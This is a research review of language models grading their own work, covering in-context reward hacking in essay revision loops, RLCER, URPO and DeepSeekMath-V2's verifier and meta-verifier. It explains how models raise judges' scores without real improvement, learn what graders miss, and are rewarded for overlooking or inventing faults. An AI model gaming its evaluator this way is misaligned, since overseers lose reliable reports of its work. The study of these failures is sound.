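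Judge errors are likely to cause more trouble over several rounds. Suppose a model may try three times and stops as soon as the judge accepts an answer. If all three answers are wrong and the judge accepts each with probability 26.5%, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.735³, or about 60%. The real figure may be lower, because a judge that rejects one wrong answer will probably reject a similar one. But if the model changes its answer in response to the judge's objections, it may also learn which errors the judge misses. The judge would need to maintain a false-positive rate of about 1.7% per answer throughout training to keep the chance of a false acceptance over three independent attempts below 5%.

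## One model as writer and grader over repeated revisions

Developers can have one model write an answer, grade it and revise it in response to the grade, rather than use a separate judge as in the previous section. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that such a loop can raise the grades without improving the answers, even if nobody trains the model.

### The essay experiment

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. In each trial, the same model acted as both judge and author, with different instructions for each role. The judge commented on the essay and graded it from 1 to 10, and the author rewrote it using those comments and grades. The loop ran five times, so each trial had six drafts, including the student's original.

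Both roles used the same rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, vivid detail, and style. The researchers hired 23 people, most with degrees in the humanities, to grade the drafts with it too. Three people graded each draft, and nobody graded two drafts from the same trial. The model also graded each draft in a separate context, without seeing earlier drafts or comments. Pan and colleagues call the model in this role the offline judge.

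GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar grades. GPT-3.5's grades then rose far above the human grades and levelled off, while the human grades fell in the last round. Both sets of grades kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human grades stopped improving after one revision or fell in the last few revisions. GPT-4 also graded its own drafts too generously, but the human grades rose in the later rounds, which narrowed the gap.

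The models' parameters never changed during the experiment. The drafts changed because each revision addressed the judge's feedback, which moved the text towards what the judge scored well, whether or not readers wanted it. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking. *Honesty to Subterfuge* describes similar behaviour in GPT-4o and o1-preview, which learned to game task instructions just by reflecting repeatedly on their earlier attempts.

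One of the published GPT-3.5 examples is an essay about leading a school choral speaking team. The judge gave the original 6 for depth and 5 for detail. The first revision mostly rephrased sentences, and the grades rose to 7 and 8. The second changed a few phrases and added two sentences at the end about the value of inspiring others, and both grades rose to 9. The third changed nothing, yet the judge lowered the grades to 8 and 7, so some of the movement in the grades was noise.

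### Why the grades drifted

Pan and colleagues also varied whether each role was given one or three earlier rounds. With GPT-3.5, the judge's grades clearly differed from the human ones when both roles were given the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three than with one. When one role was given more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. They suggest that a shared history leads the author and the judge to misread the rubric in the same way.

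The researchers also suspect that the two roles make the same mistakes because they run on the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the offline judge ran on that model too and its grades stayed close to the human ones. Seeing the earlier rounds seems to matter as well. The evidence about unequal histories is weaker, since each combination covered only 23 essays and a real gap could have failed to reach statistical significance. The researchers never paired an author and a judge from different models, so they couldn't measure how much that would have helped.

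### Evidence from newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the essay experiment with current models and human grades for every draft. The closest is probably *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026). Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each did small data science projects, from downloading the data to writing a paper. They revised each project twice after a model had graded it on 26 criteria. Every model graded its own projects and those of the other six.

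The average grade rose from 59% to 76%, and some of the improvement was real. The number of projects that ran without errors rose from 107 to 116 out of 147. Excluding projects written by Claude Haiku 4.5, other models gave the final projects an average grade of 78%, compared with 74% when the writers had revised without feedback.

Models graded their own final projects about 9 points higher than the other models did. General leniency should explain little of this gap, because every model also graded the others' projects. The gap may come from a bias toward their own writing, or from having revised the projects to address their own comments. Human teaching assistants graded only students' projects, so the study doesn't show whether self-grades or other models' grades were closer to a human's.

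*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found less favouritism when AI agents reviewed one another's research papers. Some reviewers were stricter than others. Every agent got its lowest grades from Codex and its highest from Kimi Code, but Kimi Code didn't rate its own papers above all others. A lenient grader can still do harm in a revision loop by approving weak drafts, whoever wrote them.

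Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, replaced the human graders with a program. A Gemini model converted pictures of tables into HTML, graded the result, listed its errors and revised it, seven times in all. The program scored each version from 0 to 1 against a correct table that the model never saw. The average score fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 financial tables and hardly changed on 272 tables from more varied documents.

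Repeated rewriting was enough to damage the tables, even without the judge's advice. When Kim removed the comments and just told the model to improve its work, quality fell by the same amount on the 99 tables that allowed a comparison. Rewriting alone may also have damaged the later essays in Pan and colleagues' study, which didn't test rewriting without a judge.

The judge was also little help in choosing among the eight versions of each financial table. Picking the version it graded highest lowered the average by 0.006 to 0.018 compared with the first versions, depending on how Kim broke ties, while picking the best version each time would have raised it by 0.019.

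*LLM Review* (2026) offers some evidence in the other direction. Models wrote stories and commented on one another's drafts, and a judge's average scores differed from human ratings by less than 0.02 on a five-point scale. But this judge seems to have scored the stories from outside the loop, like the offline judge in the essay experiment. Scores from inside a loop are harder to interpret. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), the scores an editor model gave rose with each revision, but the researchers checked for self-preference only by reading examples.

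Rogero (2026) concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that more capable models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways. GPT-4's smaller gap therefore may not mean that the problem fades as models improve. A stronger model may well be better both at grading essays and at finding weaknesses in an evaluator. The problem can also occur when the evaluator is not a language model. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report experiments in which agents repeatedly revised programs to improve a measured score. In 73.8% of the cases on KernelBench, the score improved but performance on the real task did not.

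### When the grader decides when to stop

The essay loop always ran for five rounds, but many systems stop once the grader accepts the draft. The agents in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, for example, revise their work up to three times if their own review scores it below a threshold. Under this kind of rule, each extra round gives the grader another chance to accept a wrong draft.

If the grader independently accepts each wrong draft with probability q, the chance that it accepts at least one in k rounds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, which generalizes the earlier calculation for three attempts. With q = 0.2 and four rounds, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

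This figure falls when the grader gives similar verdicts from round to round, and it can rise when the writer learns what the grader misses. The table gives an example of each.

| How the grader's errors behave | Chance of accepting a wrong draft | Chance of at least one acceptance in four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 in every round | 59% |
| Same verdict every time | 0.2 in round 1, then no change | 20% |
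| Some mistakes harder to spot | 0.6 on a fifth of problems, 0.1 on the rest | 47% |
| Writer learns what passes | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in turn | 83% |

Using one model for both roles may raise the acceptance rate in the first round, because the model tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes. It may also make the verdicts more alike from round to round, so that the chance of acceptance compounds less over repeated rounds. Noise in the grading makes the verdicts vary more. In the case of the choral speaking essay, the judge graded the same text differently on two occasions. With a noisy grader, a writer can sometimes pass just by submitting the same draft again.

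Stopping at the first acceptance also makes late acceptances less trustworthy. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 problems and never solves the other 50. The grader accepts every right answer and has an independent 20% chance of accepting each wrong one. In round 1, it accepts 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Only problems the model never solves remain, so every answer accepted in later rounds is wrong. By the end of round 4, the grader has accepted about 30 wrong answers, and their share of all accepted answers has risen from 17% to 37%.

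*LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated repeated peer review with language models as reviewers. After two cycles of review and revision, the reviewers had accepted every paper that a language model had written. After five cycles, 5% of the human-written papers still had not been accepted. Since the papers changed between rounds, some of the acceptances may have been deserved.

### Learning to grade from an answer key

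Training can improve a model's grading, but only if the model gets feedback when its grades are wrong. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that a self-improvement loop can be only as good as the signal that replaces human judgement.

An answer key can provide that signal. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) alternated between two kinds of training. For several steps, a Qwen2.5 model solved mathematics problems and earned rewards for right answers. It then judged whether its own recent answers were right and earned a reward for each correct judgment. PAG also uses an answer key to reward both tasks, but the model does both within the same trajectory.

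Once most of a model's answers are right, it could earn most of the grading reward by calling every answer right. Chen and colleagues therefore give it equal numbers of right and wrong answers to grade, so that giving the same verdict every time earns only half the reward. They also leave out problems on which all its answers were wrong.

The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

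| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Grading only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating between solving and grading scored 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than training on solving alone. More surprisingly, models trained only on grading solved about as many problems as models trained only on solving. For the 3B model, grading alone did as well as alternating. Grading alone also made solutions shorter. The 7B model used about a quarter as many tokens as it did after training only on solving.

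Training the models only to solve problems helped their grading less than training them only to grade did. When the models judged another model's solutions, solving-only training changed their accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Grading-only training raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points.

In this scheme, the reward for an answer depends on the answer key, not on the model's own verdict, and a generous verdict on a wrong answer earns nothing. The model therefore has no incentive to write wrong answers that it would grade as correct. However, the experiments covered only mathematics and fairly small models.

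### Writing the grading criteria (RLCER)

In RLCER, the method from *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a model solves a problem, reads one of its solutions and writes a list of criteria for judging its own reasoning. Each criterion either adds points, such as for avoiding digressions, or subtracts them, such as for failing to check special cases. A separate model with 4 billion parameters, fixed during training, decides which criteria each solution meets.

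The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and an answer key shows which are right. A criterion counts only if meeting it has a correlation of more than 0.2 with getting the right answer. Suppose four of the eight are right. If three right solutions and one wrong one meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion counts.

With only eight solutions, useless criteria can pass by luck. If four solutions are right and a random four meet a criterion unrelated to correctness, the correlation exceeds 0.2 in 17 of the 70 possible arrangements, or about 24% of the time.

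The model earns a reward for the share of its criteria that count. Without this reward, its solutions met more and more of its criteria, but the criteria became no better at predicting right answers. With it, meeting the criteria correlated more strongly with right answers and the criteria became harder to meet, which Sheng and colleagues call self-evolving rubrics.

A solution scores 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus between 0 and 1 for meeting the criteria. A solution with a wrong answer therefore scores at most 0, below the minimum of 1 for a right answer, however impressive its reasoning.

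An 8-billion-parameter model trained with RLCER averaged 48.3% accuracy over seven benchmarks in mathematics and general knowledge, compared with 46.9% when trained with rewards for answers alone. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.9% and 42.1%, respectively.

Sheng and colleagues also trained a model on the criteria alone, without rewarding right answers directly. Its accuracy on mathematics still rose, but there was no improvement when they replaced the criteria with random scores. They still used the answer key to choose which criteria counted, so this doesn't show that the method would work without known answers, and they say they don't know whether it would. RLCER also scores the chain of thought, which OpenAI advises against in its guidelines.

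### Ranking its own answers (URPO)

Requests for advice or a story have no answer key. For these requests, *URPO* (Unified Reward & Policy Optimization; Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own scores as the reward. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, reads them all together and scores each one. GRPO then uses these scores to train the same model.

Two other kinds of training data are meant to keep the scores honest. One is mathematics and coding problems that a program can check. The other is preference data, in which people or AI systems have already ranked several answers to a prompt. The model scores those answers too, and its reward is

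τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Four answers form six pairs, so if the model orders five correctly and one incorrectly, it earns (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on the preference data and the checkable problems, so it practices grading before its scores count as rewards.

GRPO also removes part of the problem seen in the essay experiment, because a model that leniently gives all eight answers a 9 learns nothing from them. But ranking a worse answer above a better one still trains the model in the wrong direction.

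The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. RewardBench measures how well a model judges answers, and AlpacaEval uses GPT-4o to rate the model's own answers to open-ended prompts. The paper doesn't report the two missing scores.

| Training | RewardBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.22 | 41.61 |
| With a separate scoring model | 83.55 (scoring model) | 42.24 |
| URPO, all three kinds of data | – | 44.84 |
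| URPO without open-ended prompts | 85.15 | 31.43 |
| URPO without checkable problems | 84.70 | 43.11 |
| URPO without preference data | 62.39 | – |

With all three kinds of data, URPO also did better on mathematics than training with a separate scoring model, averaging 35.7% against 32.7%.

The RewardBench score of 85.15, which Lu and colleagues present as evidence that the model becomes a better judge while grading itself, comes from the version without open-ended prompts, in which the model never rewarded its own answers. It shows that preference data and checkable problems can produce a good judge. The evidence for self-grading is the AlpacaEval score, which rose from 31.43 to 44.84 when the researchers added open-ended prompts. The model had scored 41.61 before any training, so most of that rise made up for a loss. Because GPT-4o rated the answers, the result doesn't show whether people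 would prefer them.

### With and without known answers

The schemes differ in what rewards an answer and in what corrects the grading.

| Scheme | Reward for an answer | What corrects the grading |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating training | Answer key | Answer key |
| RLCER | Answer key, plus criteria the model wrote | Answer key selects the criteria |
| URPO, open-ended prompts | The model's own score | Rankings of other answers |

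Self-grading adds little to the reward when an answer key can already score the answers, and the accuracy gains in the first two schemes are correspondingly small. Self-grading may be more useful after training, when the model has no key. Chen and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem and let the 1.5B model's verdicts influence the vote among them. After grading-only training, this raised accuracy on the 500 MATH problems from 55.2% to 56.4%. With the untrained model, it made almost no difference on those problems and lowered accuracy on another benchmark from 14.3% to 10.7%.

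When there are no known answers to check against, the grader depends on examples of good judgement. URPO's preference data provides such examples, but it contains rankings of existing answers, not of the new ones the policy produces during training. The model could learn to rank the examples well and still misjudge its own latest answers.

The version of URPO without preference data scored only 62.39 on RewardBench, even though its training included problems with known answers. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that practice at solving problems does little to improve grading. The grades themselves apparently have to be checked against an outside source.

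*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a scheme in which a model scores its own answers from 0 to 5 and then trains on the scored examples. If the model overrates a certain kind of answer, nothing in the scoring corrects it. DeepSeekMath-V2 has the model analyse its own proofs, which have no answer key, so it needs another way to check that analysis.

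## Checking the checker of mathematical proofs (DeepSeekMath-V2)

A proof has no answer key, so an evaluator has to judge the argument itself. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented a model that writes proofs in ordinary prose, grades them and revises them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* how they trained the model's grader, then a second grader to check whether the first one's criticisms were true. Shao also led the 2024 work that introduced GRPO.

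### Why a right answer isn't enough

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. One solution factors the expression as (n − 1) · n · (n + 1) and shows that the product is divisible by 2 because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. It then tests divisibility by 3 only for n = 1 to 10 and presents the proof as complete. The claim is true and every calculation is right, but ten examples don't cover every n. The missing step is that one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3.

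Rewarding final answers on other problems doesn't seem to teach a model to notice such gaps. Shao and colleagues report that models trained this way still write invalid proofs and often accept proofs with obvious flaws. Lean could check a formal version of a proof, but their model works only in prose.

### Learning to match the experts' scores

The researchers collected 17,503 proof problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, revising each one over several rounds because its first drafts were short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample:

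- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The divisibility proof would probably get 0, since half of the argument is missing.

The grader, called the verifier, reads a problem and a proof without a reference solution. It describes any faults it finds, then gives a score. If its score is s′ and the experts' score is s, it earns a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, provided it follows the required format. An exact match earns 1, and a score off by one level earns 0.5.

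This partial credit favours hedging. Suppose the verifier assigns a proof a 45% chance of being perfect (a score of 1), a 45% chance of being worthless (0) and a 10% chance of being in between (0.5). Giving 0.5 earns an average reward of 0.55, while giving 0 or 1 earns 0.50, so the verifier gets the highest average reward by giving the score to which it assigns the lowest probability.

### Right scores for the wrong reasons

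A more serious weakness is that the reward does not depend on the faults the verifier reports. The verifier could report a nonexistent error in the divisibility proof's factorisation, give the proof 0, and earn the full reward. A model that revised the proof in response would rewrite a sound step and leave the gap.

Current models often reject an invalid proof without properly explaining what is wrong with it. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested eleven models on 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. Experts had analysed each proof in full. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. The figure dropped to 55.1% when a rejection counted only if the model also found the faults the experts had found and explained them properly. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with an inadequate explanation.

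Shao and colleagues' remedy is meta-verification, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict their ratings. The ratings follow these rules:

- 0 if none of the reported faults is real
- 0.5 if only some are real, or if they are all real but the analysis words something inaccurately or gives a score that doesn't fit them
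- 1 if there is nothing to object to

The verifier's reward is now its old reward multiplied by this rating. The table shows its possible rewards for the divisibility proof if the experts gave the proof 0.

| Verifier's analysis | Verifier's score | Reward for the score | Meta-verifier's rating | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the gap and invents another fault | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
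| Only invents a fault | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no faults | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rating of 1 in the last row is deliberate, because the meta-verifier's instructions require it to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the experts' score can penalise the verifier for missing a fault.

Meta-verification works for a worthless proof but less well for a half-right one. If the experts gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier scores it as perfect, the verifier earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the verifier gives the correct score but reports a fault that isn't there, it earns nothing. So if a proof probably has a small fault that the verifier can't locate, the verifier does better by accepting the proof. Meta-verification removes the incentive to invent faults but leaves a mild incentive to overlook minor ones.

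Shao and colleagues then trained a single model to do both jobs, using the experts' proof scores and their ratings of analyses.

### What the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 means

With the new reward, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation. The verifier scored the proofs as accurately as before.

The ratings came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied part of the training reward. They would probably have risen somewhat even if the verifier had only learned what the meta-verifier accepts. Ratings from experts who had no part in the training would help show whether the analyses improved.

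The figure also doesn't measure missed faults. A verifier could raise its average rating by reporting fewer faults, since an analysis that reports none gets full marks. A general shift towards leniency is unlikely, because it would have made the verifier's scores less accurate, and their accuracy stayed steady. But the verifier could still be inventing fewer faults in good proofs while missing more in bad ones.

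Kong and colleagues provide the closest independent test of this kind of reward. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model, Intern-S2-Preview, to judge proofs. One version earned a reward for the right verdict, and another for an analysis that matched the experts'. They then made further changes, each on top of the last, and tested every version on 94 proofs held out of training. The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns.

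| Version | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the analysis | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more hard proofs labelled by experts | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accepting only if eight checks all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
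| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

Rewarding the analysis raised the rejection rate for invalid proofs by 4.8 points, or fewer than five proofs. Adding valid examples produced a larger gain. Most of the hard proofs the experts labelled were invalid, so training on them had made the model reject too many proofs.

The result is stronger support for the principle than for DeepSeek's version of it. Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier was given the experts' analysis of each proof, so it could also penalise missed faults. It agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. DeepSeek's meta-verifier had to judge whether a fault was real without such an analysis.

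### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

The verifier's score then served as the reward for a generator, the model that writes proofs. Shao and colleagues noticed that when the generator had to write and grade a proof in the same output, it tended to grade the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, so they began to reward honest grading too.

Each output now contains a proof, Y, followed by the generator's analysis of that proof, Z. If the format is right, the reward is

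R = 0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) · ms

The symbols have these meanings:

- **R_Y** is the reward for the proof. It equals s.
- **s** is the verifier's score for the proof: 0, 0.5 or 1.
- **R_Z** is the reward for the self-analysis.
- **s′** is the score the generator gives its own proof.
- **ms** is the meta-verification score of the self-analysis: 0, 0.5 or 1.

The reward for a half-right proof with an honest and accurate self-analysis is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.62. In the next table, ms is 1 in every row except the last.

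| Proof | Self-assessment | s | s′ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | honest | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Worthless | claims to be perfect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half right | honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Half right | claims to be perfect | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Perfect | honest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect | reports an invented fault (ms = 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 |

The generator can't increase its reward by writing a bad proof and correctly identifying its flaws. A worthless proof receives at most 0.24, a half-right one between 0.38 and 0.62, and a perfect one at least 0.76. These ranges don't overlap because the weight on self-assessment is less than half the weight on the proof.

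Rewarding honest self-assessment can still have a large effect on training. If four attempts at a hard problem are all worthless, rewarding only the proofs gives no update. With the self-assessment term, if only one attempt includes an honest self-assessment, it earns 0.24 and the other three earn 0. Standard GRPO then reinforces that attempt as strongly as it would a lone correct proof. The generator can therefore learn to recognise failure on problems it can't solve.

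To earn the honesty reward, though, the generator has to identify the fault. Suppose it correctly judges that a proof is only half right, but has a probability p of naming the real fault and otherwise names an imaginary one. Reporting a fault earns 0.38 + 0.24p on average, and claiming that the proof is perfect earns 0.50, so the generator earns more by making the false claim when p is below one half.

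The formula also defines honesty relative to the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal error and scores the proof 1, the generator earns 1 for rating the proof perfect, but only 0.76 for reporting the error and rating the proof 0. Training then teaches the generator not to report errors that the verifier misses.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines a reward given to a model for claiming, without evidence, that a statement is derivable or a program is correct, even if the claim is false. Models that were better at producing checkable evidence bluffed less. By contrast, DeepSeek's reward penalizes a false claim whenever the verifier detects the error.

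### Replacing the experts' labels

Shao and colleagues alternated between training the verifier and the generator so that the verifier wouldn't fall behind, as a fixed judge would. Each new generator started from the latest verifier, and the next verifier started from a model that could both generate and verify proofs.

The verifier needed correct scores for the generator's newest proofs, and expert labelling became slower as the errors grew subtler. The researchers first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to work from. Later, they automated the labelling:

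1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the model carries out m meta-verification checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If none of the analyses contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the dataset.

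Suppose the verifier analyses the divisibility proof 16 times and k is 2. Ten analyses accept the proof, four give it 0 because of the gap, and two give it 0 because of an imaginary mistake in the factorisation. If the checks confirm the four analyses that report the gap and reject the other two, the label is 0, even though most analyses accepted the proof.

Running the verifier repeatedly helps when it finds a fault only occasionally. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding the fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 81% with 16 analyses and more than 99% with 64. Checking a reported fault is also easier than finding one. If each check has an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority of five checks is right 94% of the time.

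The method can't catch a fault that the verifier never detects. If all the analyses accept a flawed proof, nothing reaches the meta-verification stage, so the proof gets a label of 1 and the next verifier trains on it as an example of a perfect proof. Running more analyses doesn't help here, because their errors aren't independent.

Automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two training iterations. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but give no figure. The rate of disagreement on proofs labelled 1 would be particularly useful, because proofs whose faults were missed receive that label.

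### Revising proofs after training

The generator's reward covers a single output, which contains one proof and one self-analysis. The generator is instructed to draft, check and repair its argument while it reasons, but training doesn't reward it for improving an earlier output in a later round. Multi-round revision happens afterwards, at test time.

In the simpler procedure, the generator receives its previous proof and self-analysis and tries again. It stops when it gives its proof a perfect score or reaches the maximum number of attempts, which the researchers varied from one to eight. This helps with proofs too long to finish within the 128,000-token output limit.

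The second procedure uses far more computation:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of the problem and analyses each one 64 times.
2. It selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. It pairs each of these with eight analyses, preferring those that report faults, and writes a new proof from every pair.
4. The new proofs join the pool, and the process repeats for up to 16 iterations or until one proof passes all 64 checks.

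Each iteration can therefore add 512 proofs. This stopping rule is much stricter than accepting the first proof that a grader approves, but the search also gives flawed proofs many chances to pass. If a subtle error escapes each check with an independent probability of 90%, a proof containing it passes all 64 checks about 0.12% of the time. If all 8,192 proofs that 16 iterations could produce contained such an error, about ten would be expected to pass. If the error escaped each check only 80% of the time, the expected number would be about 0.005. The rule is therefore reliable only for errors that the model catches fairly often.

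### Who graded the results

| Result | Grader |
|---|---|
| 5 of 6 problems solved at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | Mathematical experts |
| 4 of 6 problems solved, and partial credit for another, at the China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Mathematical experts |
| 118 of 120 points on the Putnam 2024, an American undergraduate competition | Mathematical experts |
| Better single attempts than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems | DeepSeek's own verifier |
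| Better proofs with more attempts, on 31 problems shortlisted for the IMO 2024 | DeepSeek's own verifier |

The first three results are the strongest evidence that the system works. All three used the larger search, so they show what the model can do with a lot of computation. The best human score on the same Putnam was 90.

The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the generator usually identified real faults in its proofs. This suggests that flawed proofs seldom passed every check, though Shao and colleagues don't report how many did.

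The last two results are weaker evidence. DeepSeek's generator had been trained to get high scores from earlier versions of the verifier that graded it, and its competitors hadn't. On the shortlisted problems, the proofs that the generator rated best also got higher scores from the verifier than its average proof. But the generator had been rewarded for predicting the verifier's scores, so this agreement doesn't show that either model's ratings were correct.

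DeepSeek's own experts also graded the model on IMO-ProofBench, giving it 99.0% on the 30 basic problems and 61.9% on the 30 advanced ones. In the Nvidia report *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) regraded the published proofs with another DeepSeek model as the judge. Averaging 64 gradings of each proof gave 73.8% on the advanced set, well above the experts' score. The average hid the few gradings in which the judge found a serious fault. When any zero among the 64 gradings set a proof's score to zero, the result fell to 57.7%. Yang and colleagues chose this stricter rule after seeing how generous the average was, so other proofs are needed to confirm that it gives scores close to those of human experts.

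### Successors

Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek's method of repeated generation, checking and revision with a much smaller model, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. It scored 35 of 42 points on the IMO 2025. A former gold medallist graded every solution except the one to problem 2, which a language model graded. On the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, its score rose from 40.7% in the first round to 53.4% in the fifth under the stricter rule. The judge was the model that had written the proofs and checks the smaller model learned from, so the grading wasn't fully independent.

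In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 4 billion parameters. They describe DeepSeek's training as expensive and hard to reproduce, because its data and reward functions aren't available and several stages require human judgement. They first had their model imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, including incorrect ones, which they thought could still teach it how to write a proof.

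For reinforcement learning, they gave up reference-free grading. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a fixed model, GPT-OSS-20B, used it to score proofs from 0 to 7. A marking scheme makes the grader's task easier, but it has the same weaknesses as other rubrics.

Qu and colleagues also trained their model over several rounds, which DeepSeek hadn't done. The model works for a while, receives a summary of its progress, and continues. It did about as well with one round as a version trained without this procedure, and better throughout with more rounds. Its lead was largest over the first three rounds, the number used in training.

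A procedure added only at test time also helped. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes how QED-Nano writes a pool of proofs, repeatedly merges random selections of them, and then compares the resulting proofs in pairs until one is left. This raised its score on IMO-ProofBench from 40.0% to 56.9%, but used about 22 times as many tokens.

### How reliable proof graders are

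In the hardest independent test, graders had to find errors that people had planted. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted subtle mistakes into solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 test cases scored from 0 to 7. They measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and that penalises large differences most.

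Agreement between two experts was 0.76. Models given a reference solution and a marking scheme stayed below 0.70. Without these aids, as in DeepSeek's setting, the best model reached only 0.53.

Ospanov and colleagues also trained two Qwen3.5 models on solutions with errors inserted by a language model. With the reference material, agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.35 for the smaller model and from 0.36 to 0.47 for the larger one. Without it, they reached only 0.07 and 0.06. This suggests that examples of flawed proofs aren't enough to teach a model to grade without reference material. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's training would fail, because these models learned by imitation and answered without reasoning first.

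Graders do better when they only have to decide whether a proof is fully correct. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models on this task with olympiad proofs. The models' accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect proofs, was between 80.7% and 85.4%, compared with 66.4% for the LeanPRM verifier on the same test. Giving every proof the same verdict would score 50%.

Models that write proofs well don't always grade them well. Kong and colleagues compared how well eleven models did both on 31 problems. The better writers usually rejected more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78), but writing ability had a correlation of only 0.21 with the balanced grading score. GPT-5.5, the best writer, rejected many valid proofs over harmless omissions or notation. It also missed kinds of error that it seldom made itself. It accepted 25 proofs with structural faults, such as an incomplete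 argument, though only 2 of its own 94 failed proofs had such faults. This supports DeepSeek's decision to train grading as a separate skill.

### Where proof-writing systems now stand

DeepSeekMath-V2 no longer has the best olympiad results. According to the leaderboard that Yang and colleagues cite, Aletheia had scored 91.9% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench by March 2026. Like DeepSeekMath-V2, Aletheia generates, checks and revises proofs.

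Some of the strongest recent systems use Lean for the final check. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote a proof and another reviewed it without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A program then confirmed that the proof established the original formal statement. The system solved all six problems of the IMO 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and also with Kimi-K3, an open model. It also solved all 672 problems in a collection from past Putnam competitions. On Lean-Eval, a set of research-level theorems, it solved 251 of 304, compared with 112 for GPT-5.6 alone.

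Each mathematics problem came with a formal statement, so the system didn't have to translate the problem into Lean. Part of the reviewing agent's job is to catch work based on a misreading or a weakened version of the task.

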